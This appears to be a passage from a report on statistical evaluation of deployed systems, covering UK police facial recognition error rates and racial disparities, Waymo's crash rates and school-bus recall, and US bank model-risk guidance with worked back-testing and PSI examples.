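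The data at 0.60 are less reassuring than that verdict. With the looser settings, the software falsely matched four Asian volunteers, three Black volunteers and no White volunteers, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If each error had been equally likely to fall on any volunteer, the chance that none of the seven would fall on a White volunteer was about 0.55^7, or 1.5%. Combining the Asian and Black groups after seeing the results makes this evidence look stronger than it is, but the pattern is still a good reason to run a larger test.

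Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, responded that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases. The figures support the claim about race at low thresholds, but not the claim about sex. At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men.

### What the result depends on

These rates apply to one algorithm at particular thresholds and watchlist sizes. Mansfield estimated that, with a watchlist of 10,000 images and a threshold of 0.60, the false alert rate was one in 4,300 for Black men and below one in 10,000 for White men. With a watchlist of 1,000 images, which is more typical for South Wales, he estimated a rate below one in 100,000 for every group. A difference between groups may therefore have little effect with a short watchlist but lead to regular false stops with a long one.

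Results for one algorithm are also weak evidence about another. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of historical bias in the algorithm police use to search a national database for suspects after a crime. A different company, Cognitec, makes that algorithm, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it separately. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) also tested a live system from a third company, Corsight, using the data it had collected in 2022.

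Even for NeoFace, the absence of false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 is weaker evidence than it appears. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4,000, or 0.075%, and dividing by 17.8 gives the 0.004% in the table. But the 4,000 passes came from only about 400 people, and a person whose face resembles one on the list may trigger a false alert on every pass. At 0.62, both false alerts came from the same volunteer. Counting people instead of passes raises the bound about tenfold, to 0.04%, or one in 2,400.

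### The same false alert rate with and without arrests

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year from September 2024. The force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and had 10 false alerts, a rate it gives as 0.0003%. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the threshold was 0.6 and that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct.

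False alerts per face = 10 / 3,000,000 ≈ 0.0003%

False alerts per alert = 10 / 2,077 ≈ 0.5%

Both calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. Shoppers need the rate per face to judge how likely they are to be wrongly flagged when they walk past the camera. An officer about to stop someone needs the rate per alert, which is one in 208, more than a thousand times as high.

The false alert rate per face is also about 50 times lower than the laboratory test predicted. At one false alert in 6,000 faces, the Met would have had 500 false alerts, and Garbett reports that its watchlists have kept growing, which should have raised the number further. Newer software, sharper cameras or better watchlist photographs may explain part of the gap. The way the Met labels alerts may also contribute, because when officers decide not to stop someone, they have to judge from the images alone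 whether the match was right. The Met also can't calculate its true identification rate, because it doesn't know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began a six-month trial at London stations in February 2026. It also uses NeoFace, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By the end of the trial it had scanned more than 500,000 faces with no further alerts, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) puts the cost at about £320,000.

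For comparison, the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, that scanned almost as many faces as the railway trial. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) covers a police trial in Western Australia.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false | Arrests |
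|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 3 | 0.5% | 962 |
| Croydon, 2025–26 | Over 470,000 | At least 173 | 1 | 2 | At most 0.6% | 173 |
| London stations, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1.38 million | 283 | 9 | 7 | 3.1% | 122 |

The railway trial did as well as the Met on false alerts per face. Its precision was zero, but it produced only one alert, too few to estimate precision. The absence of correct alerts among half a million faces is much stronger evidence. By the rule of three, it implies a true rate of correct alerts below about 6 per million faces, compared with about 690 per million for the Met. At the Met's rate, the station cameras would have produced about 340 correct alerts.

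The most likely explanation is that very few people on the watchlist walked past. British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* describes the targets as people linked to serious and high-harm offending. The Met looks for a wider range of people and often works in crime hotspots. The cameras may also have missed some wanted people, since Mansfield found that the true identification rate fell from 91% to 85% in dense crowds. That drop is far too small to explain the result by itself, but a worse fault in the set-up could. Police could have checked for one by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

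Police in Western Australia announced an error rate of 0.00065%, or nine false alerts in 1.38 million scans, and Civil Liberties Australia publicly disputed the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Dividing the nine false alerts by the 292 total alerts, instead of by the number of scans, gives a rate of 3.1%.

A target set per face can also be much too lenient. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes an immigration trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead with a target false alert rate of 0.1%. Applied to the Met's three million faces, that target would allow 3,000 false alerts, more than the number of correct alerts. The Holyhead trial had no false alerts, but it scanned only about 7,500 faces.

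### Eight of the ten people were Black

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small, the imbalance was not statistically significant and performance was in line with expectations. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it disturbing that 80% of the innocent people wrongly flagged were Black.

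Whether the imbalance could be due to chance depends on who walked past the cameras. If a share *p* of the scanned faces belonged to Black people and everyone faced the same risk, the chance that at least eight of 10 false alerts would involve Black people is

45*p*^8(1 − *p*)^2 + 10*p*^9(1 − *p*) + *p*^10

| Black share of scanned faces | Chance of at least 8 in 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in the 2021 census) | 1 in 260,000 |
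| 27% (Lewisham, the borough with the highest share) | 1 in 1,400 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

The makeup of the crowds is uncertain. The closest evidence is Garbett's finding that 145 of the Met's 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards where the White share of residents was below the London average. The share of Black people in the crowds was therefore probably above 13.5%, although people on a shopping street don't necessarily live nearby. But the share would have to be close to half for the result to be plausibly due to chance.

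The Met is right that 10 cases are too few to show how large the disparity is. The 95% confidence interval for the Black share of false alerts runs from 44% to 97%. But the 10 cases do make equal risk very unlikely, unless the crowds were very different from London's population. The Met may have compared the false alerts with something else, such as the ethnic makeup of everyone the system flagged, but that would not test whether Black and White passers-by face the same risk.

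Chaggar's 80% figure is accurate, but it measures a share of errors, not the risk to any individual. If 27% of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, their risk was about 10 false alerts per million faces, against about 1 per million for everyone else, which is a large relative difference between two very small risks.

The cause could be the algorithm, the watchlist or both. A false match requires a similar face on the list, so a list with many young Black men will tend to produce more false alerts for young Black men who walk past. Mansfield suggests that police could estimate this effect in advance by running volunteers' photographs against the watchlist they plan to use.

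Raising the threshold to 0.64 might prevent most of the false alerts. But if the true identification rate fell from 85% to 79%, as it did in the test, the Met would lose about 146 of its 2,067 correct alerts to avoid at most 10 false ones.

### Stops and scans that no error rate counts

Even when an alert is correct, officers may find no reason to act. According to Garbett, officers arrested 1,130 people after alerts in 2025 and stopped another 925 without taking further action. Few of the 925 can have been false matches. Many were probably people on the watchlist who were complying with their court conditions. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's figures are consistent with this, since only 46% of its alerts led to an arrest, but the force considers checks on sex offenders one of the system's purposes.

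A count of false alerts also doesn't distinguish a brief conversation with police from a frightening one. In February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to the summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Garbett says they held him for 30 minutes.

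The laboratory test was unlikely to reveal this kind of error. It included a pair of identical twins, and the live system never confused them, but both were on the watchlist, so each twin matched their own entry better than the other's. In searches with still photographs, the twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above the threshold. If only one had been on the watchlist, the other would probably have triggered an alert.

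The scan is an intrusion for people who object to it, even if it takes a fraction of a second and the system deletes the result. Yet every scan of someone police are not looking for counts as a success in the rate per face. The number of faces scanned per arrest better measures how many people police scan for each result. It was about 3,100 for the Met, 2,700 in Croydon and 11,300 in Western Australia, while the railway trial made no arrests from more than 500,000 scans. This measure still leaves out people who avoid a protest because of the cameras.

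### The law in late 2026

England and Wales have no law specifically about police facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, subject to human rights, equality and data protection law. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim. It held that the policy sets clear enough limits, because it restricts the cameras to three kinds of situation, such as crime hotspots, and sets criteria for watchlists.

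The ruling does not settle whether the system is accurate, fair or worth using. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the system's reach and effectiveness. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was expected.

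On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced government plans for a dedicated law. The law would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the law through the Police Reform Bill.

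Police would be allowed to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This addresses the main weakness of the railway trial, but the announcement does not specify how likely wanted people's presence must be or what error rate is acceptable. Meanwhile, British Transport Police is extending its trial to Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

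## Driverless taxis: crashes per million miles and the human comparison

Human drivers are a natural comparison for driverless taxis, because they use the same streets and governments have counted their crashes for decades. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison is still difficult, because taxi companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes and drive on different mixes of roads.

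### The conditions a car may drive in

The operational design domain of a driverless car is the conditions it is approved to drive in, such as particular areas, road types, speeds and weather. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes the domain of Waymo's early service. The cars drove at any hour within fixed parts of each city, in parking lots and on roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, but not on motorways. They drove in light rain and light fog, but not in heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand.

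A company can also shrink the domain when it finds a hazard. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fix, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo restricted motorway driving in another recall that year, in which NHTSA reported that cars could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed.

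A crash rate applies only to the conditions in which the company measured it. A car that stays in the depot during storms will have a lower crash rate than one that drives through them, even if both drive equally well.

### Why official reports cannot rank companies

California has long published reports from companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads. The reports list the miles driven and the number of disengagements, which are occasions when the system or a safety driver switched off automated driving. Dividing miles by disengagements seems to give a way to rank the companies.

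Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why disengagement figures don't reliably measure safety. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so one that tests in central San Francisco may record more disengagements than one that tests in a quiet suburb. A company can also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to take over later, which makes testing more dangerous. California's disengagement reports left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity. New state rules have since changed what companies must report.

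Since July 2021, NHTSA has required companies across the United States to report crashes on public roads that cause any property damage, injury or death if automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. But the reports omit the mileage needed to turn crash counts into rates. Companies also differ in how much they learn about their crashes, early reports may be incomplete, and several reports may describe the same crash.

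Crash rates per million miles can mislead unless both sides count the same kinds of crash in the same place. When both count only police-reported crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 1.7 and the human rate is 5.9. But Waymo must report every scrape, while human drivers rarely call the police about one. Comparing Waymo's reportable crashes in San Francisco up to October 2023 (16.5 per million miles) with the national rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers (4.1) makes Waymo look four times as dangerous. Kusano and colleagues argue that a 2024 study by Cummings made this mistake.

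### Building a matched human benchmark

Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, started with outcomes recorded for both Waymo and human drivers, such as crashes with a police report or a reported injury. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports, left out those with a safety driver at the wheel, and divided by the company's driverless mileage. For the human rate, they used police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways.

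They then corrected the human rate for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. If police record 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68:

1.91 recorded per million miles / 0.68 ≈ 2.8 per million miles

The taxi and human crash rates must also count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet with an average record look almost 80% worse than average.

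Waymo has since begun weighting the human crash rate by where its own cars drive within each city, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It can't do the same for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### From 7 million to 271 million miles

The first two rows below come from Kusano and colleagues' peer-reviewed study, and the others from Waymo's latest release, which uses a similar method.

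| Outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 7.1 million | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 7.1 million | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

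The human injury crash rate is higher in the later data, probably because a smaller share of Waymo's driving is now in Phoenix. Human drivers there have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in San Francisco.

The early injury result was based on only four Waymo crashes, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 44% to 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2023) first announced reductions of 85% for injury crashes and 57% for police-reported crashes. At the human rate, there would have been about 20 injury crashes over the same distance, so a single extra Waymo crash would change an 85% reduction to 80%.

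A second peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

The latest release shows the same pattern. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. Waymo's advantage is much smaller in rear-end collisions, where it had 88 injury crashes and human drivers would have had an expected 169. Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The data include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into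 the back of a Waymo.

### Three serious crashes, and how many deaths

Waymo states that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. These two figures are enough to recover the counts. If *E* is the expected number and *O* the observed number, then *E* − *O* = 55 and, using the more exact figure of 94.82%, *O* = 0.0518 × *E*. So

*E* = 55 / 0.9482 ≈ 58

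*O* = 58 − 55 = 3

Three crashes is a small number on which to base a percentage. If serious crashes occur independently, a count of three is compatible at 95% confidence with a long-run average of 0.62 to 8.8 over the same distance. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a very large improvement.

The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 91%.

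Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, they would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes. The chance of having none at that rate is e^−1.9, or 15%, so human drivers could easily have had the same record. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had none, the expected number was about 10, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

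Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how many miles such a comparison would take. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse requires

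3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths, and the three serious crashes may include fatal ones. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human figure also covers all US roads, including motorways and country roads where Waymo has driven little or not at all, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison.

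Waymo's researchers have also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method provides evidence from realistic cases without waiting for more deaths, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents the car and the people around it.

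### Disputes over the benchmark and its authors

For minor crashes, the choice of human benchmark can change the result of the comparison. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's record in San Francisco with two benchmarks, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used a third.

| Source of the human rate in San Francisco | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Difference |
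|---|---|---|---|
| Police records, corrected for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% more |
| Uber crashes reported to a state regulator | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9% fewer |
| Ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% fewer |

Waymo's rate varies because the comparisons cover slightly different crashes and periods. The human rate varies sixfold, mainly because recording equipment picks up bumps that nobody reports, including some that cause no damage. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, crashed 65% less often than human drivers by the third benchmark, but about four times as often by Chen and Shladover's. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that their results for minor crashes are inconclusive.

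The injury results are less sensitive to the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate in the latest release would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Empty cars could also bias the comparison, because a taxi between fares has nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of airbag-deployment crashes is also 82% lower.

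Critics can also object that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars, while a taxi passenger might otherwise have had a sober professional in a new car. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring the effect on road safety today, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers would probably shrink its advantage but not reverse it, because they would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's.

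Insurance claims provide a partial check. The reinsurer Swiss Re counted liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Claims don't depend on police reports, and they exclude many crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo took part in the research, so the evidence is not fully independent.

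Company authorship is therefore a weakness, though outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash, its mileage and the data on human drivers, so anyone can repeat the calculation or substitute another benchmark. They still have to trust the company's mileage figures. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general tension in evaluating systems in use, because the organisation with the best data usually also has an interest in the result.

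The evidence is thinnest where Waymo is expanding. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and the cities in the comparison get almost no snow. The totals also combine every software version since the service began, so a dangerous new release would hardly change an average over 271 million miles.

### Passing stopped school buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a fault of this kind. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, and a car waiting for a school bus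 would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, near children who were getting off. A media report led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Meanwhile, Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in such events and identified the cause. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

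No car hit anyone in these incidents, so they added nothing to the crash rates above, which would have shown the problem only after a collision. A useful rate would divide citations by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. Dividing by miles makes the rate look tiny, because cars drive very few of their miles near a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in just over seven weeks is one per 1.2 million miles.

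The number of known incidents also depended on whether school buses had cameras. The Austin school district had put them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, records that the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late November 2025 and had asked the company not to operate while children were being picked up or dropped off. That would have temporarily narrowed the operational design domain. A district without cameras could have had just as many incidents without knowing about them.

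The problem continued after the November software update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigation board, describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. This failure involved a human error that the update did not address. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

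Human drivers are clearly far from perfect around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers in this situation, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but testing it requires knowing the share of school bus encounters in which each group passes illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at human passing rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

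In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

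The hazard remained after the update, but the update may have reduced it even if most incidents came afterward. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the update could include nine months of school. If 40% of incidents fell in the first period and 60% in the second, the monthly number would have dropped by two-thirds. If the fleet also grew, the drop per encounter would be even larger. NHTSA needs the number of encounters in each period to tell how much the update helped.

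### Testing the evidence with an evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that before evaluators interpret data from a system in use, they write down what would have to be true for the data to support their claim. They call this an evaluation contract. The table applies its five requirements to two of Waymo's claims.

| Requirement | "Fewer injury crashes than human drivers" | "Safer than human drivers around school buses" |
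|---|---|---|
| Construct: the outcome represents the ability in the claim | Yes, for crashes, but not for obeying traffic law | Illegal passes would be a good measure, and collisions are too rare |
| Exposure: the denominator counts opportunities to fail | Driverless miles | Needs encounters with stopped buses, which the recall report does not give |
| Domain: the claim covers only the conditions measured | Same counties and road types, with no motorways | Must specify the city, school hours and software version |
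| Capture: evaluators know how events enter the data | Mandatory reports for Waymo, corrected police records for people | Bus cameras, citations and Waymo's own monitoring, each with different coverage |
| Governance: outsiders can examine the data and comparator | Waymo chose the benchmark but published the data | The recall report mentions human passing rates but gives no figures |

The first claim is well supported, provided it is limited to the cities and roads Waymo has measured. The second fails mainly on exposure. The contract is useful here because it separates these two claims, which both sound like "safer than human drivers."

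It has limits, which Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it conceptual. It sets no pass mark for any requirement, so two evaluators could disagree about whether Waymo's published data make up for the company's choice of benchmark. It also starts from a claim that somebody has already decided to make, so an evaluator could have approved the injury comparison in September 2025 without thinking of school buses.

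Finding such hazards requires a separate list of situations in which the car could do harm, with a test for each. Kusano and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate does not establish that a system is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo says it checks every release against a range of safety criteria before putting it on the road, but the August 2025 release still had the fault. Testing each new version on recorded encounters with stopped school buses might have caught it.

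## What rules require: US bank models and the EU AI Act

Hospitals, police forces and Waymo largely chose their own metrics and thresholds. Two of the most developed sets of rules are US bank regulators' guidance on models and the European Union's AI Act, and neither sets a metric and a limit that most systems must meet. The bank guidance explains in detail how to test models, but it has no legal force. The AI Act is binding law, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

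### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate their losses in a recession. In April 2011 two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing these models. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is usually called SR 11-7. It defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A sound model can therefore still create a high risk if a bank misuses it, for example by applying a model built for car loans to mortgages.

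The main principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and can get it changed. SR 11-7 says this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on launching on time, or the influence if managers can ignore them.

Banks were to validate a model by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. They were to review every model at least once a year. The regulators considered validation especially important in good economic times, when recent data contain few defaults and risk estimates can become too optimistic.

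On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this advice with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks under Federal Reserve supervision, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
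| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Limits on errors | The bank's "predetermined thresholds" | The bank's "established performance thresholds" |
| If results fall outside the limits | Adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

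SR 26-2 also gives more weight to materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, such as the value of the loans it prices. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and regulators generally see more risk in a model that helps meet legal requirements. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. Assessing materiality resembles calculating operational risk, but the regulators attach no numbers to it.

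The new advice is explicitly voluntary. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The advice may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it has many complex models.

The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider it new and fast-changing, so each bank must decide for itself how to control such tools. SR 11-7 covered methods that turned qualitative inputs into a quantitative output, so it would probably have covered a language model that reads a loan application and estimates the risk of default. SR 26-2 stops applying when a bank replaces a traditional credit score with such a model, although the decision and the possible losses are the same.

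The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 advice on examining credit-scoring models.

### Back-testing a credit score

Both versions of the guidance recommend outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not draw on when building the model. The comparison has to match the model's forecast horizon, so a bank that predicts defaults within 12 months must wait 12 months to check its predictions.

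Suppose a bank back-tests its credit model on 10,000 loans.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 44 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 150 |
| High | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 260 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 | 454 |

The model put the bands in the right order, but 26% more borrowers defaulted than it predicted. A bank that looked only at the AUC, which measures ranking, could miss this and go on charging too little interest and setting aside too little money for losses. Since the ranking still works, the bank can probably recalibrate the model by raising its predicted default rates, especially in the high band, instead of building a new one.

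If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total more than about 37 from the expected 360, so a gap of 94 would be strong evidence of a fault in the model. But borrowers share an economy, and a rise in unemployment can push many of them into default together. One bad year is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it would be if the 10,000 loans defaulted independently.

A back-test also doesn't show whether another model would have done better, so banks run a challenger model on the same loans and compare its results with those of the model in use. Suppose each model selects the 2,000 loans it rates riskiest, and 260 of the current model's selections default, compared with 290 of the challenger's. The two selections share 1,500 loans, so the difference comes entirely from the other 500 in each. Among these, 30 of the current model's loans defaulted and 60 of the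 challenger's did. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, again assuming independent defaults.

With the challenger, the bank would have had 30 fewer defaults for the same number of refusals. Whether that justifies a switch depends on the loss per default and the cost of replacing the model.

Both comparisons leave out applicants the bank turned down, because someone without a loan can't default on it. If the current model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, the back-test won't show the error. The Met has a similar problem with wanted people who pass its cameras unnoticed. A bank can collect some of the missing data by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it has to accept the extra losses.

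### The population stability index

Because a 12-month back-test describes loans made at least a year ago, banks also look for earlier signs of trouble. One is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved from the mix in a reference period. The bank divides applicants into bins, usually by credit score, and calculates

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

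The expected shares come from the reference period and the actual shares from recent applicants. If two bins each held half the applicants and now hold 60% and 40%, then

PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

The credit-scoring industry's rule of thumb is to treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, look more closely at a value between 0.1 and 0.25, and act on anything higher. If two bins start with equal shares, the split must shift to about 66/34 for the PSI to reach 0.1 and to about 74/26 for it to reach 0.25. Credit-scoring textbooks have passed on these thresholds, which aren't based on a statistical test or an estimate of a bank's losses. SR 26-2 doesn't include them.

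The fixed limits also ignore sample size. When the reference sample is large and nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly

(number of bins − 1) / (number of recent applicants)

By chance alone, a small lender's PSI would average about 0.09 with 10 bins and 100 applicants a month, and would exceed 0.1 in about one month out of three. For a lender with 100,000 applicants a month, chance contributes only about 0.0001. A PSI of 0.05 would then be an unmistakable shift, but it would count as stable under the customary limit.

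Even a real shift in inputs does not necessarily make a model less accurate. Suppose half a bank's applicants are low-risk, with a 2% default rate, and half are high-risk, with a 10% rate. If the high-risk share rises to 60%, the PSI is 0.04 and the overall default rate rises from 6% to 6.8%. A model that still estimates both groups correctly will predict that rise. If instead the mix stays at half and half but a recession raises the high-risk group's default rate to 15%, the PSI is zero, yet the overall default rate rises to 8.5% while the model still predicts 6%.

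### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

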